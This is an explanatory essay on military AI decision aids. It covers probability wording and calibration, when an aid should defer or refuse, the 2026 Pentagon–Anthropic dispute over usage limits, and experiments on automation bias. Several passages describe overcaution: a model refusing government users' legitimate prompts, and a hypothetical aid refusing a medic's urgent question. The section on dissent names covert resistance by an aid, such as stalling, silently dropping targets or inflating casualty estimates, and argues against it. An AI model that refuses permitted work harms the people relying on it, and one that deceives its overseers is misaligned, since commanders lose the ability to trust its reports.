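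Kent proposed five terms with numbers attached, in which "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points. Wark's survey of analysts, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on "probable" and much disagreement on other terms. Even so, photo-interpreters used "probable" for evidence so strong that Kent would have written "almost certain". Official standards also differ. NATO doctrine sets "likely" at 60 to 90%, while the American standard sets it at 55 to 80%. Software that combines reports from several agencies or allies can easily hide such differences.

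A vague word can also mislead the person making the decision. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. In their report to President Kennedy, they wrote that the plan had "a fair chance of success", according to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018). The report's author meant "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean the odds were favourable.

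The current American rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, or ICD 203, published as ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. The directive sets seven bands of likelihood:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
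| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

ICD 203 separates likelihood, the chance that something is true or will happen, from confidence, which describes how good the basis for that estimate is. Anyone can have high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. An analyst whose only source is an untested informant might think an ambush 80% likely but have low confidence in the estimate. To avoid confusion, the directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. If an aid identifies a building and displays "confidence: 0.94", the officer cannot tell whether the figure is the likelihood that the identification is correct or a rating of the evidence.

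The directive also covers the faults in the three examples. Analysts should describe what affects the quality of their sources, including the "age and continued currency of information". They should separate reported information from their own assumptions, assess other explanations, and say what new evidence would change their judgment. These rules apply to intelligence agencies' written products, but a buyer could copy most of them into a software contract.

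The directive's confidence levels are the part least worth copying. The National Intelligence University found that agencies used them inconsistently because the directive had never defined them. An aid would do better to show the reasons for high or low confidence, such as the number of independent sources, their dates and what information is missing.

### How well people do it

The Canadian government's intelligence analysts came close to good calibration. Mandel and Barnes studied 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts in its Middle East and Africa division made between March 2005 and December 2011. In internal drafts, the analysts gave each forecast a probability on a nine-step scale from 0/10 to 10/10. Two outside experts coded the outcomes.

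The forecasts correctly indicated whether an event would happen in 94% of cases. Their Brier score was 0.074, whereas a forecaster who always quoted the overall rate of events would have scored 0.240. Most of the 0.074 reflected imperfect discrimination. Calibration error added only 0.016, mainly because the analysts were too cautious. When the researchers made the forecasts more extreme, for instance by changing 75% to 90%, the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. They warn other agencies to study their own forecasts before copying this correction. The same warning applies when an aid moves to a new theatre.

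The main analysis excluded forecasts with ambiguous outcomes, about a fifth of those with numbers. Scoring these as partly true raised the Brier score only to 0.090. Tetlock and Mellers suspected that the questions were easy, since more than half the forecasts were almost perfect and 59% looked less than six months ahead. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up on 3,622 forecasts, again found good calibration and too much caution, and did not support the explanation that the questions were easy.

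Officials who answer quickly do much worse. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, so, like Aid C, they would have done better by answering 50% to everything. They had little at stake, whereas the Canadian analysts wrote reports that managers reviewed and colleagues often discussed. The questions also differed, so the two studies do not show how much of the gap comes from review. But an officer with a minute to assess a target is in a position closer to that of the survey respondents than to that of the Canadian analysts, and a buyer should not expect that officer to correct a badly calibrated aid by instinct.

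Feedback improves probability estimates. In Friedman's survey, a randomly chosen group first spent about two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence, and scored 0.274 against 0.291 for the others (lower is better). Yet *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organisations do not track the accuracy of their forecasts. Software can easily log every probability it gives, but it is harder to find out what each building really was, including those that nobody struck.

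### What to show a busy commander

For *Uncertainty handling in estimative intelligence*, Isaksen and McNaught interviewed ten senior Norwegian officers, most of whom preferred estimates in words. The sample is small and from one country, but it suggests that commanders would resist an aid that displayed only numbers.

Showing both the word and the number is a good compromise, provided that they are next to each other. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 members of the public sentences from American intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant. With the word alone, the answers overlapped the ICD 203 range by 32% on average. With the official range in brackets beside the word, the overlap rose to 66%. A link to the full table or a pop-up under the mouse helped little, and only 4 of 12 people in a pilot noticed the pop-up.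 Designers should therefore not hide the number behind a link or in a pop-up to save screen space.

Basing scales of probability terms on evidence of how readers interpret them would also help. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) found that people understood such scales better than the official American and British ones.

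Words can also push the reader towards a decision. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) reports that verbal probabilities convey an implied recommendation more clearly than the probability itself, and that numbers do the reverse. For example, "It is unlikely that the building is a school" sounds like permission to strike, while "There is a 30% chance that the building is a school" sounds like a reason to stop, even though 30% is within the ICD 203 range for "unlikely".

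Ranges suit quantities, such as the number of vehicles in a column or its time of arrival. They are less useful for a yes-or-no question, because "60 to 80%" normally supports the same decision as "70%". A range's width may show that the estimate is shaky, but not what to do about it. The officers in Isaksen and McNaught's study all thought it important to know whether further collection could change the decision. An aid can answer that by stating how long a drone flight would take and how far its result could move the estimate.

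An aid should also list several possible answers with a likelihood for each, because people tend to overestimate the likelihood of whichever answer they are shown. For 280 questions, Friedman asked one group for the chance that a statement was true and another group for the chance that its opposite was true. The two averages should have added up to 100%, but they added up to 110%. An officer could make the same mistake if the aid asks only "Is this a command post?" An answer such as "Command post 60%, clinic 30%, other 10%" makes the officer consider the clinic. Most of the Norwegian officers wanted such a list, but only if time allowed.

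A commander with a few seconds can use a probability word with its number, the main alternative, and the date of the latest independent evidence, which together fit on two lines. With a few minutes, the commander can also use the list of sources, the main assumption, and an estimate of how much waiting would help. The aid should show the short version first and keep the rest on the same screen.

### The objection that numbers convey false precision

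Many intelligence professionals object that a number makes a guess look like a measurement. Mark Lowenthal warns in his intelligence textbook, which Friedman, Baker and colleagues quote, that numerical probabilities may convey "a degree of precision that does not exist". Dhami (2018) reports in *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis* that Canadian analysts also found it hard to calculate a number when the uncertainty came from missing knowledge. The objection about false precision is stronger for software, which can print "94.5%" even when the base rate behind it is a guess.

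Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested whether the extra precision of numerical forecasts contains information by rounding 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament to the vaguer scales that agencies use. Rounding to three levels, such as low, moderate and high confidence, worsened the average Brier score by about 12%. Rounding to the seven ICD 203 bands worsened it by only 0.7%, or 6% for the best forecasters. The extra precision therefore contains some information, but sensible rounding keeps most of it. The stronger argument for numbers is that writer and reader will understand them the same way.

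Another experiment tested the fear that numbers make decision-makers reckless. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, gave national security officials invented proposals with the probabilities in either words or numbers. Numbers did not increase support for action. One group of 199 read about a hostage rescue. Their average support for the rescue on a seven-point scale was 4.5 with numbers and 5.3 with words, and support for waiting for more information was higher with numbers. Caution is not always right, since the hostages may be moved during the delay.

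The same study partly supports the objectors, because using numbers made officials more overconfident when they had to estimate probabilities themselves. An aid should therefore base its figures on its tested record and round them to the precision that record supports. If it has no basis for an estimate, it should say so. Kent reserved the word "possible" for such cases and wanted no adjective in front of it.

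### A recommendation written badly and well

Suppose the aid in the first example flags Building 212 from a satellite image, and an agency report then repeats the finding. A bad recommendation might read:

> Building 212 confirmed military. Confidence 94.5%. Two sources. Strike recommended.

The software has counted one image twice, which turned 49% into 94.5%. It also gives no date and no alternative. A better version, which assumes that an analyst reading drone video would be as accurate as the software and make independent errors, might read:

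> There is a roughly even chance (about 50%) that Building 212 is in military use. If not, it is probably a civilian warehouse. The latest independent evidence is from 2 June, nine days ago. The recommended next step is to fly a drone over the building before deciding on a strike. This takes 40 minutes, and the result would raise the estimate to about 95% or lower it to about 10%. The current estimate is based on one satellite image, labelled by software. Tuesday's agency report uses the same image and adds no weight. The estimate also assumes that 1 building in 20 in this district is military.

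## When a decision aid should defer, object or refuse

The better recommendation on Building 212 proposed a drone flight because a 50% chance of military use could not justify a strike. A decision aid needs a rule for when to hold back like this, and ways to respond when a target record looks out of date, a plan seems mistaken or an order appears unlawful. Most of these responses leave the commander's authority intact, although public debate tends to treat them all as disobedience.

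### Four acts

In the earlier example, the request was for ten sites to strike along the air corridor, and the doubtful walled yard was the tenth. Instead of simply complying, an aid could do any of the following.

| Act | What the aid does | What the commander still has |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral | Lists nine sites, makes no recommendation on the yard, and passes it to the intelligence section with its reasons | The decision, plus a person's answer on the yard if it arrives in time |
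| Warning | Lists all ten and marks the yard's record as old and contradicted | The decision, the full list and a reason to check one entry |
| Dissent | Lists the sites, but reports that the corridor runs past launchers the enemy moved last night | The decision, the list and an argument against the plan |
| Refusal | Does not produce the list | The decision, without the aid's help in carrying it out |

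Deferral and refusal can look alike on a screen because both leave a gap in the output. An aid defers when it lacks the evidence or skill to answer well, so better evidence could change its response. It refuses because of a limit set by its developer or buyer, or acquired in training. An aid that presents a refusal as "insufficient data" misleads the commander, who may send an aircraft to collect evidence that will not change the response.

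### The deferral rule

In 1957, the engineer C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule for when to defer, for machines that read printed characters. If a digit was smudged, the machine could guess or pass it to a clerk, which is now called the reject option. The same reasoning applies to a targeting aid.

Let *p* be the chance that the aid's best recommendation is wrong, *C* the harm from a wrong recommendation and *R* the harm from referring the question to a person. Recommending does *p* × *C* harm on average, and referring does *R*. The aid should therefore recommend only when *p* is below *R* ÷ *C*. If a wrong recommendation does 100 units of harm and a referral does 2, the limit is 2%. If the enemy is about to move and delay raises the harm from a referral to 10, the limit rises to 10%.

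This version leaves out the reviewer's mistakes. Later research includes them under the name "learning to defer", which David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel introduced in 2018. If the reviewer is wrong 5% of the time, the expected loss from a referral is 2 for the delay plus 5% of 100 for the mistakes, or 7 in total. Referral is then worthwhile only when the aid's chance of error is above 7%.

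| Cost of the referral itself | Refer above this chance of error, if the reviewer is never wrong | If the reviewer is wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 7% |
| 10 | 10% | 15% |

Higher stakes do not always favour referral. If a wrong recommendation costs 1,000 instead of 100, and a referral costs 2, the limit falls to 0.2% with a perfect reviewer but only to 5.2% with the fallible one. It can never fall below the reviewer's own error rate, since nothing is gained by passing a grave question to someone more likely to get it wrong. (A person must still approve the strike. The rule governs only whether the aid offers that person a recommendation.)

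The aid should also use a separate reviewer error rate for each kind of case. An analyst might be wrong about 2% of daylight photographs and 20% of radar images, which would put the limits at 4% and 22%. Learning-to-defer systems estimate such differences from past cases that both the machine and the person answered, but military staffs seldom have such cases with known outcomes. Reviewers also make more mistakes as referrals increase, so an aid that refers too much makes each referral less useful.

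The rule fails if the aid is badly calibrated. Aid C in the previous section estimated a 1% chance of error for every site but was wrong about 30% of them. With a 2% limit, it would never refer a site, and the average loss from its mistakes would be 30 per site. Sending every site to the fallible reviewer would reduce the average loss to 7.

### Whoever sets the costs sets the policy

Suppose the drone flight over Building 212 finds signs of military use, which leaves about a 5% chance of error. With a limit of 2%, the aid passes the question to an analyst. With a limit of 10%, it recommends a strike. The evidence is the same, but the higher limit assumes that delay does more harm. A vendor who sets that harm at 10 has decided that a 5% chance of hitting the wrong building doesn't require an analyst's review.

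A single penalty for every mistake hides another choice, because it treats striking a clinic and sparing a missile battery as equally bad, and few commanders would. If the penalty is 500 for striking a civilian building, 100 for sparing a military one and 2 for referring the case to a perfect reviewer, the aid may recommend a strike only when the chance that the building is civilian is below 0.4%. It may recommend leaving the building alone when the chance that it is military is below 2%.

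The law of armed conflict does not specify numerical weights for consequences such as delay, and an engineer should not set them by default. Under joint doctrine, the commander already sets priorities and approval rules in the first phase of the targeting cycle, and should set these weights then too, in writing, with the legal adviser's comments. A commander whose troops are under fire may have good reason to give delay more weight. The software should log who changed the weight and when, and show the current limit beside each recommendation.

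### Too many warnings

An aid defers when it cannot answer a question well, and it warns when the material may be faulty. A large target list produces many warnings. Suppose a staff holds 1,000 targets and 20 of them have bad records, such as one that still lists a clinic as a barracks. If an aid flags 90% of the bad records and 10% of the good ones, it flags 18 bad records and 98 good ones, so only 18 of its 116 warnings are right.

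The warnings are still useful. A flagged record is nearly eight times as likely to be bad as one picked at random. At ten minutes per record, checking the flagged ones takes about 19 hours, compared with 167 for the whole list. But an officer who opens the warnings one by one finds that about five in six are false, and soon expects the next one to be false too. If officers dismiss half the warnings unread, they will miss about nine of the 18 real faults that the aid flagged, as well as the two it didn't.

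Making the aid less sensitive reduces false warnings but causes it to miss more bad records. If it caught 70% of the bad records and wrongly flagged 2% of the good ones, it would give about 34 warnings, of which 14 would be right. It would miss six bad records, up from two.

Ranking the warnings is a better first step. The aid can multiply the chance that a record is bad by the harm a mistake would do. An old record for a building beside a playground would then come before an equally old one for a radar on an empty ridge. If the top 30 warnings contained 12 of the 18 real faults, a staff could find those 12 in five hours. But if the database had no record of the playground, the aid would rank that warning near the bottom, so the ranking should also use a source outside the target folder, such as recent imagery or a public map.

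Software can also hold a nomination until an officer answers the warning. A useful answer states what the officer checked, for example "image from 9 June shows the radar still in place". Ticking a box proves only that someone saw the warning. At two minutes each, 116 answers would take almost four hours, and tired officers would start pasting in the same sentence. A staff should therefore require answers only for the highest-ranked warnings. A commander needs a way to override even those in an emergency. Every override should go on record, because people do bypass warnings, as press reports suggest they did before the Minab strike.

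A warning about a record should usually go to the intelligence officer who maintains it, who can check and correct it. The commander often has little time to check the record and no way to correct it. The military lawyer should also see warnings that concern civilians, and the board that validates targets should see any that remain unresolved. Sending each warning to several people also prevents any single officer from suppressing it.

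A decision aid should send its criticism of a draft plan first to the commander and the chief of staff, and record it in a log that investigators can open later. If every criticism went straight to inspectors, commanders might keep their doubtful plans out of the software, and then nobody would criticise them.

### What staff officers owe a commander

Military staffs had customs for giving unwelcome advice long before they had software. Before a decision, a staff officer has a duty to give the commander the facts and an honest professional opinion, even when the commander will dislike them. Once the commander has decided, the officer carries out the order as well as possible, provided it is lawful. Some headquarters also appoint a red team, a group that challenges the plan or argues the enemy's side. Its members can criticise freely because the commander asked them to.

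The duty to refuse unlawful orders is narrow. American military law generally presumes that orders are lawful, and subordinates disobey at their own risk. The presumption does not cover a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime.

Candour carries over well to software because it consists of information and reasons. An aid can point out that a plan relies on a bridge that a flood destroyed last week. The custom about timing also carries over, so an aid should object once, before the decision, and only if the objection could change that decision. It should then do the work properly and raise the matter again only if new evidence arrives.

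Red-teaming may carry over even better. Many division staffs skip the wargame. A language model told to find weak points in their plan could list them in minutes. This would be better than no test, though it would not replace a wargame. The staff should use a different model from the one that drafted the plan, since a second copy of that model would probably overlook the same things.

A decision aid has no career at stake, so it has no reason to keep quiet for fear of a bad evaluation, as a major might. Language models can still show a similar deference through sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. The lack of career risk also makes an aid's objections less informative than a person's. When a colonel offers to resign over a plan, the commander learns how strongly a well-informed person believes it will fail. A model loses nothing by objecting and can produce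 a hundred objections in a minute, so its objections deserve attention only for the evidence they contain and for how often its past objections proved right.

An officer's duty to refuse applies less well to a decision aid than the duties to defer and object. It rests on personal responsibility, since a court can punish an officer for committing a crime under orders or for disobeying a lawful order, but it cannot punish software. An officer with doubts can also telephone the unit near the target or ask a lawyer, while an aid often has only the data it was given. An enemy who learned what makes the aid refuse could trigger a refusal, for instance by marking a missile site as a school on a public map.

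Copies of a model also make the same mistakes. Suppose 50 headquarters receive similar orders, and each has a human adviser with an independent 5% chance of misjudging them. Two or three advisers will probably be wrong. If all 50 headquarters instead use one model, and it misjudges that kind of order, they will all get bad advice at once. Uniformity can also be a safeguard. If a model reliably refuses to help with unlawful orders, a commander can't get around the refusal by trying another copy, as they might by finding a more willing officer.

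### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic brought the question of refusal to court. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that in autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions on military use and accept a contract term allowing "all lawful uses". It also says that on January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

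Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In a public statement, Anthropic said it had "never raised objections to particular military operations". Both limits still allowed a staff to use Claude to analyse intelligence or draft plans for a human commander.

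The Pentagon's main argument was about authority. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* makes the fuller democratic case that elected legislators decide what is lawful and an elected president directs the military, whereas the public never elected Amodei and cannot hold him to account.

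This is a serious argument against letting a supplier direct operations, but it does not show that a supplier must sell on any terms. A government that dislikes a company's terms can normally buy elsewhere. That was hard here because Claude was the only model of its kind in the Pentagon's classified systems. CSIS quotes Emil Michael, the undersecretary who led the negotiations, as saying the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor".

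On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the term. Otherwise he would label the company a "supply chain risk", or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the label, which he formally imposed on March 3. The military kept using Claude during a transition of up to six months. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the transition was almost complete.

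Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On August 27 the California court ruled largely for the company. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the label did not fit a procurement law aimed at sabotage by adversaries. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The court also said the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

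On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the label under a separate 2018 law by two votes to one. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its advocacy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute did not authorise the action. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority's reading of the statute, which relied on a dictionary for key parts.

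The label remains in force under the 2018 law. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November. Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The company argues that the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

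### Contract limits and refusals on the screen

Anthropic's two limits were purely contractual, though much of the public argument confused them with refusals by the software. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company could not enforce them technically, see the military's prompts, or change or shut down a model once the military had it. Michael had warned in a memo that Anthropic might alter Claude "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", but the court found no evidence that it could do so. If an officer had broken one of the limits, Anthropic could have complained or sued, but Claude would not have stopped working.

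Some of the evidence supports the Pentagon's concern. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. A staff under attack could not safely depend on a phone call to a supplier. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to it.

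The models themselves can also refuse. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the appeals court observed that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. The California order describes how staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, had some prompts refused in 2025. They were using the ordinary commercial model, not the version for national security users, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

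An "any lawful use" clause settles what the government may ask for, but a model may still refuse because of how its developer trained it. At the appeals hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports. The same could happen with any company's language model, so a buyer has to test for refusals whatever the contract says.

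CSIS reports that SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to supply models for classified networks. Hegseth's January order implies that their contracts allow any lawful use, and he told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised the same concerns. OpenAI and the Pentagon reportedly also agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. Amodei runs a competitor, so his remark is weak evidence of how the layer works. A buyer would need to know whether the layer can block a request, who can change its settings, and what the officer sees when it intervenes.

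### Arguments for and against refusal

A decision aid that refuses requests in battle can endanger its own side. For example, a medic whose unit has been exposed to nerve gas might ask it how much antidote to give. If the developer trained the aid to avoid anything connected with chemical weapons, it might refuse while soldiers suffocate. The incident at the health agency was less urgent, but it shows that a model can refuse to help people with legitimate work.

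Much of the danger comes from surprise, because a staff can plan around a limit it knows about, as it does with the range of a gun. Anthropic offered to keep Claude available during a handover to another supplier, so that its departure would not disrupt operations. That offer addresses the fear that a supplier might withdraw during a war, but it does not help the medic.

The case for refusal is strongest when an order is plainly criminal, such as an order to list a hospital's patients for killing. Software could make such a crime faster and reduce the number of people who have to take part. When a cell of 20 people does work that once took more than 2,000, far fewer people can refuse. An aid that refused would restore some of the protection that those extra people provided.

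If an aid judged the lawfulness of every request, nearly all of its refusals would be mistakes. Suppose one request in 10,000 is plainly criminal, and the aid recognises 99% of these but wrongly objects to 0.5% of the rest. In 10,000 requests, it would object correctly about once and wrongly about 50 times. If it refuses each time, the staff loses its help on 50 legitimate tasks, some of them urgent. If it states its objection but still helps, the staff loses perhaps a minute on each task, though the one criminal request may go ahead.

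### Open dissent without covert resistance

An aid can take a middle position between obeying silently and refusing whenever it objects. It states its objection openly, does the task if the commander confirms it, and never resists in secret. Secret resistance would include stalling, leaving a target off a list without comment, or falsifying an estimate. For example, an aid that expects a strike to kill five civilians might report 30 to prevent the strike. Even if the strike was a bad idea, a commander who discovered the deception would have reason to ignore the next honest estimate of 30. Openness also protects the staff from the aid's mistakes, because officers can correct a mistaken objection only if they can see it.

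A buyer could add a short list of tasks that the aid will openly refuse, limited to obvious crimes. The buyer and the developer would agree on the list in writing and, before deployment, test it with legitimate requests, like the medic's, that resemble the forbidden ones. When the aid refuses, it should say so at once, name the rule and direct the officer to a person who can review the request.

This position is compatible with the Pentagon's demand, since a commander can overrule the aid's objections and an obvious crime is not a lawful use. It is also compatible with Anthropic's two limits, which do not require the model to refuse anything. It therefore settles how the aid should behave, but not whether a supplier may restrict how the military uses it.

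This position is weakest when an order is unlawful but not obviously so. If the aid objects and the commander confirms the order, the aid helps carry it out, and the targeting officer, the lawyer or the pilot must stop it. Relying on them is reasonable while they see the objection and have time to think about it. If software takes over more of their work, or leaves them 72 seconds for each decision, the case for letting the aid refuse becomes stronger.

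## Experiments and surveys on people who receive AI advice

An aid's objections protect a staff only if officers read and consider them. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how people treat a machine's advice, at first with students and pilots. Researchers have since run similar experiments with officer cadets and serving soldiers. The newer results are more mixed than the public debate about automation bias suggests.

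### Early experiments in flight simulators

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that writers on military AI still cite. Eighty students flew simple simulated flights, in which they kept a symbol on a moving target, watched four gauges and pressed a button as they passed points on a map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. The researchers warned these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for six others.

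Aviation Today (2000) reported that students with a decision aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without one missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, even though gauges on the same screen showed that the instructions were wrong. According to Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, these students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%.

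The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those who didn't. The new errors are hard to see in the average because the aid's help with ordinary events outweighs the mistakes in unusual ones. In targeting, an unusual case may be a clinic that a database still lists as a barracks.

### Nine thousand civilians

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied the same question using a military task. Horowitz is the former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09. The study, published in a journal in 2024, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary's. They then usually received advice attributed to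 either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

Familiarity with AI affected how often people changed their answers on an AI's advice. The predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate what they know. If they are right, a short introductory course on AI could make a wary staff overconfident.

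Two problems weaken the curve as evidence. It counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so the fall to 16% could reflect either better judgement or more stubbornness. Its upper end is also based on few people, since only 25 of roughly 9,000 respondents answered both questions about AI correctly.

People also changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often when the image was harder to read, and less often if they had done well in practice. An officer who finds a radar image hard to interpret is therefore likely to rely on the aid more, although the aid may also be less accurate on that image.

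### The West Point experiment

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, in May 2025. The cadets came from a compulsory course on international relations. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

Each participant first practised on five aircraft, with no time limit and immediate feedback. Ten test rounds followed, five easier and five harder. In each round, the participant compared the aircraft's wings and tail with a guide and chose "friendly" or "enemy". Advice then appeared in eight of the nine possible conditions, which combined three features:

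- The adviser was an AI or a human analyst.
- The screen described the adviser as extensively tested and trained for these conditions, or as still in testing and training.
- The advice was right or wrong, at random.

In the ninth condition, the screen said that the participant's team was out of reach, and the first answer stood.

To measure over-reliance, Kahn and colleagues counted how often participants switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice. They used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the guide.

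| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switches to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 | 143 |
| Switches as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Predicted rate when the AI's advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The two percentages for each group describe the same kind of mistake. The lower one is the share of all rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right and the mistake was impossible. The higher one counts only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, which were about half of the total, so the rate roughly doubles. It also comes from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and views of AI. Given the uncertainty in the estimates, the rate is between about 4% and 12% for cadets and between 15% and 21% for civilians.

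The higher figures are more useful to a commander because they estimate how often a wrong recommendation gets past the person checking it. They are probably still too low for that purpose, because some participants had already chosen the wrong answer before the AI agreed with them, and the calculation counts them as not following bad advice.

### The figure for rejecting good advice

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%. They conclude that algorithm aversion was more common than automation bias in both groups, and that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice.

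The published counts do not support this conclusion, because the measure appears to count cadets who already agreed with the AI as having rejected its advice. The cadets' 44.4% is 229 of the same 516 rounds. If the AI was right in about half of those, or 258, the cadets would have rejected correct advice almost nine times in ten. But they had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, so in most of the rounds where the AI was right, they had probably already given the same answer and had nothing to change.

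The paper acknowledges that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the AI. Separating these two reasons would require counting the cadets who first answered wrongly, received correct advice and still kept their answer. Without that count, the experiment is poor evidence about under-reliance, though it is good evidence about over-reliance.

### Why the cadets did better

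The cadets' lower rate of over-reliance is unlikely to be due to chance, but its cause is unclear. The authors suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped. Defense One made a stronger claim in its headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), although the experiment did not test any training.

The groups differed in other ways. All the cadets attended an American military academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. Men made up 72% of the cadets and 43% of the civilians. The civilians also answered in 2022, three years before the cadets and before chatbots came into wide use. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap matters little because the task requires no knowledge of technology, but how people treat a machine's advice could still have changed in that time.

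The cadets were also much better at the task. The civilians identified only 52% of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, so they had good reason to take advice. The gap between the groups remains in a statistical model that adjusts for practice scores. But in the same model, neither knowledge of AI nor opinions about it predicted who would follow wrong advice, which counts against the idea that lessons about AI protected the cadets.

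The result may not carry over to a headquarters. A cadet could check the AI's answer by comparing a wing with a picture, but a commander who receives a course of action has no similar reference to check it against. The cadets had no experience of command, and nobody would die if they were wrong. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, which were common in the 1999 experiment, because participants never had to notice something an adviser had failed to mention.

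An aid in real use would also be right far more than half the time, which could make its rare mistakes harder to catch. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. The cadets' 8.3% could therefore understate the problem for an accurate aid.

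### What a label about testing does

The cadets changed their answers more often when the screen described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when it described the adviser as still in testing (4.6%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference. Among the civilians, the label barely mattered (11.7% against 11.4%). The paper's summary tables give overall rates about twice as high without explaining why, so the difference between labels is more reliable than the exact percentages.

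Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of good calibration, since a well-tested aid normally deserves more trust. In the experiment, the aid labeled as well tested deserved no more trust than the other, because the advice was right or wrong at random under both labels. The cadets could not have known that, and the one sentence they read on a screen nearly doubled the adviser's influence because they believed it.

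Vendors have an interest in making the label that describes an aid's testing sound reassuring. The words "extensively tested" would raise an officer's trust even if the vendor had never tested the software. A more useful label would state where the buyer tested the aid, on how many cases, and how often the aid was wrong. If the vendor replaces the underlying model, the label should return to "still in testing" until the buyer has repeated the tests.

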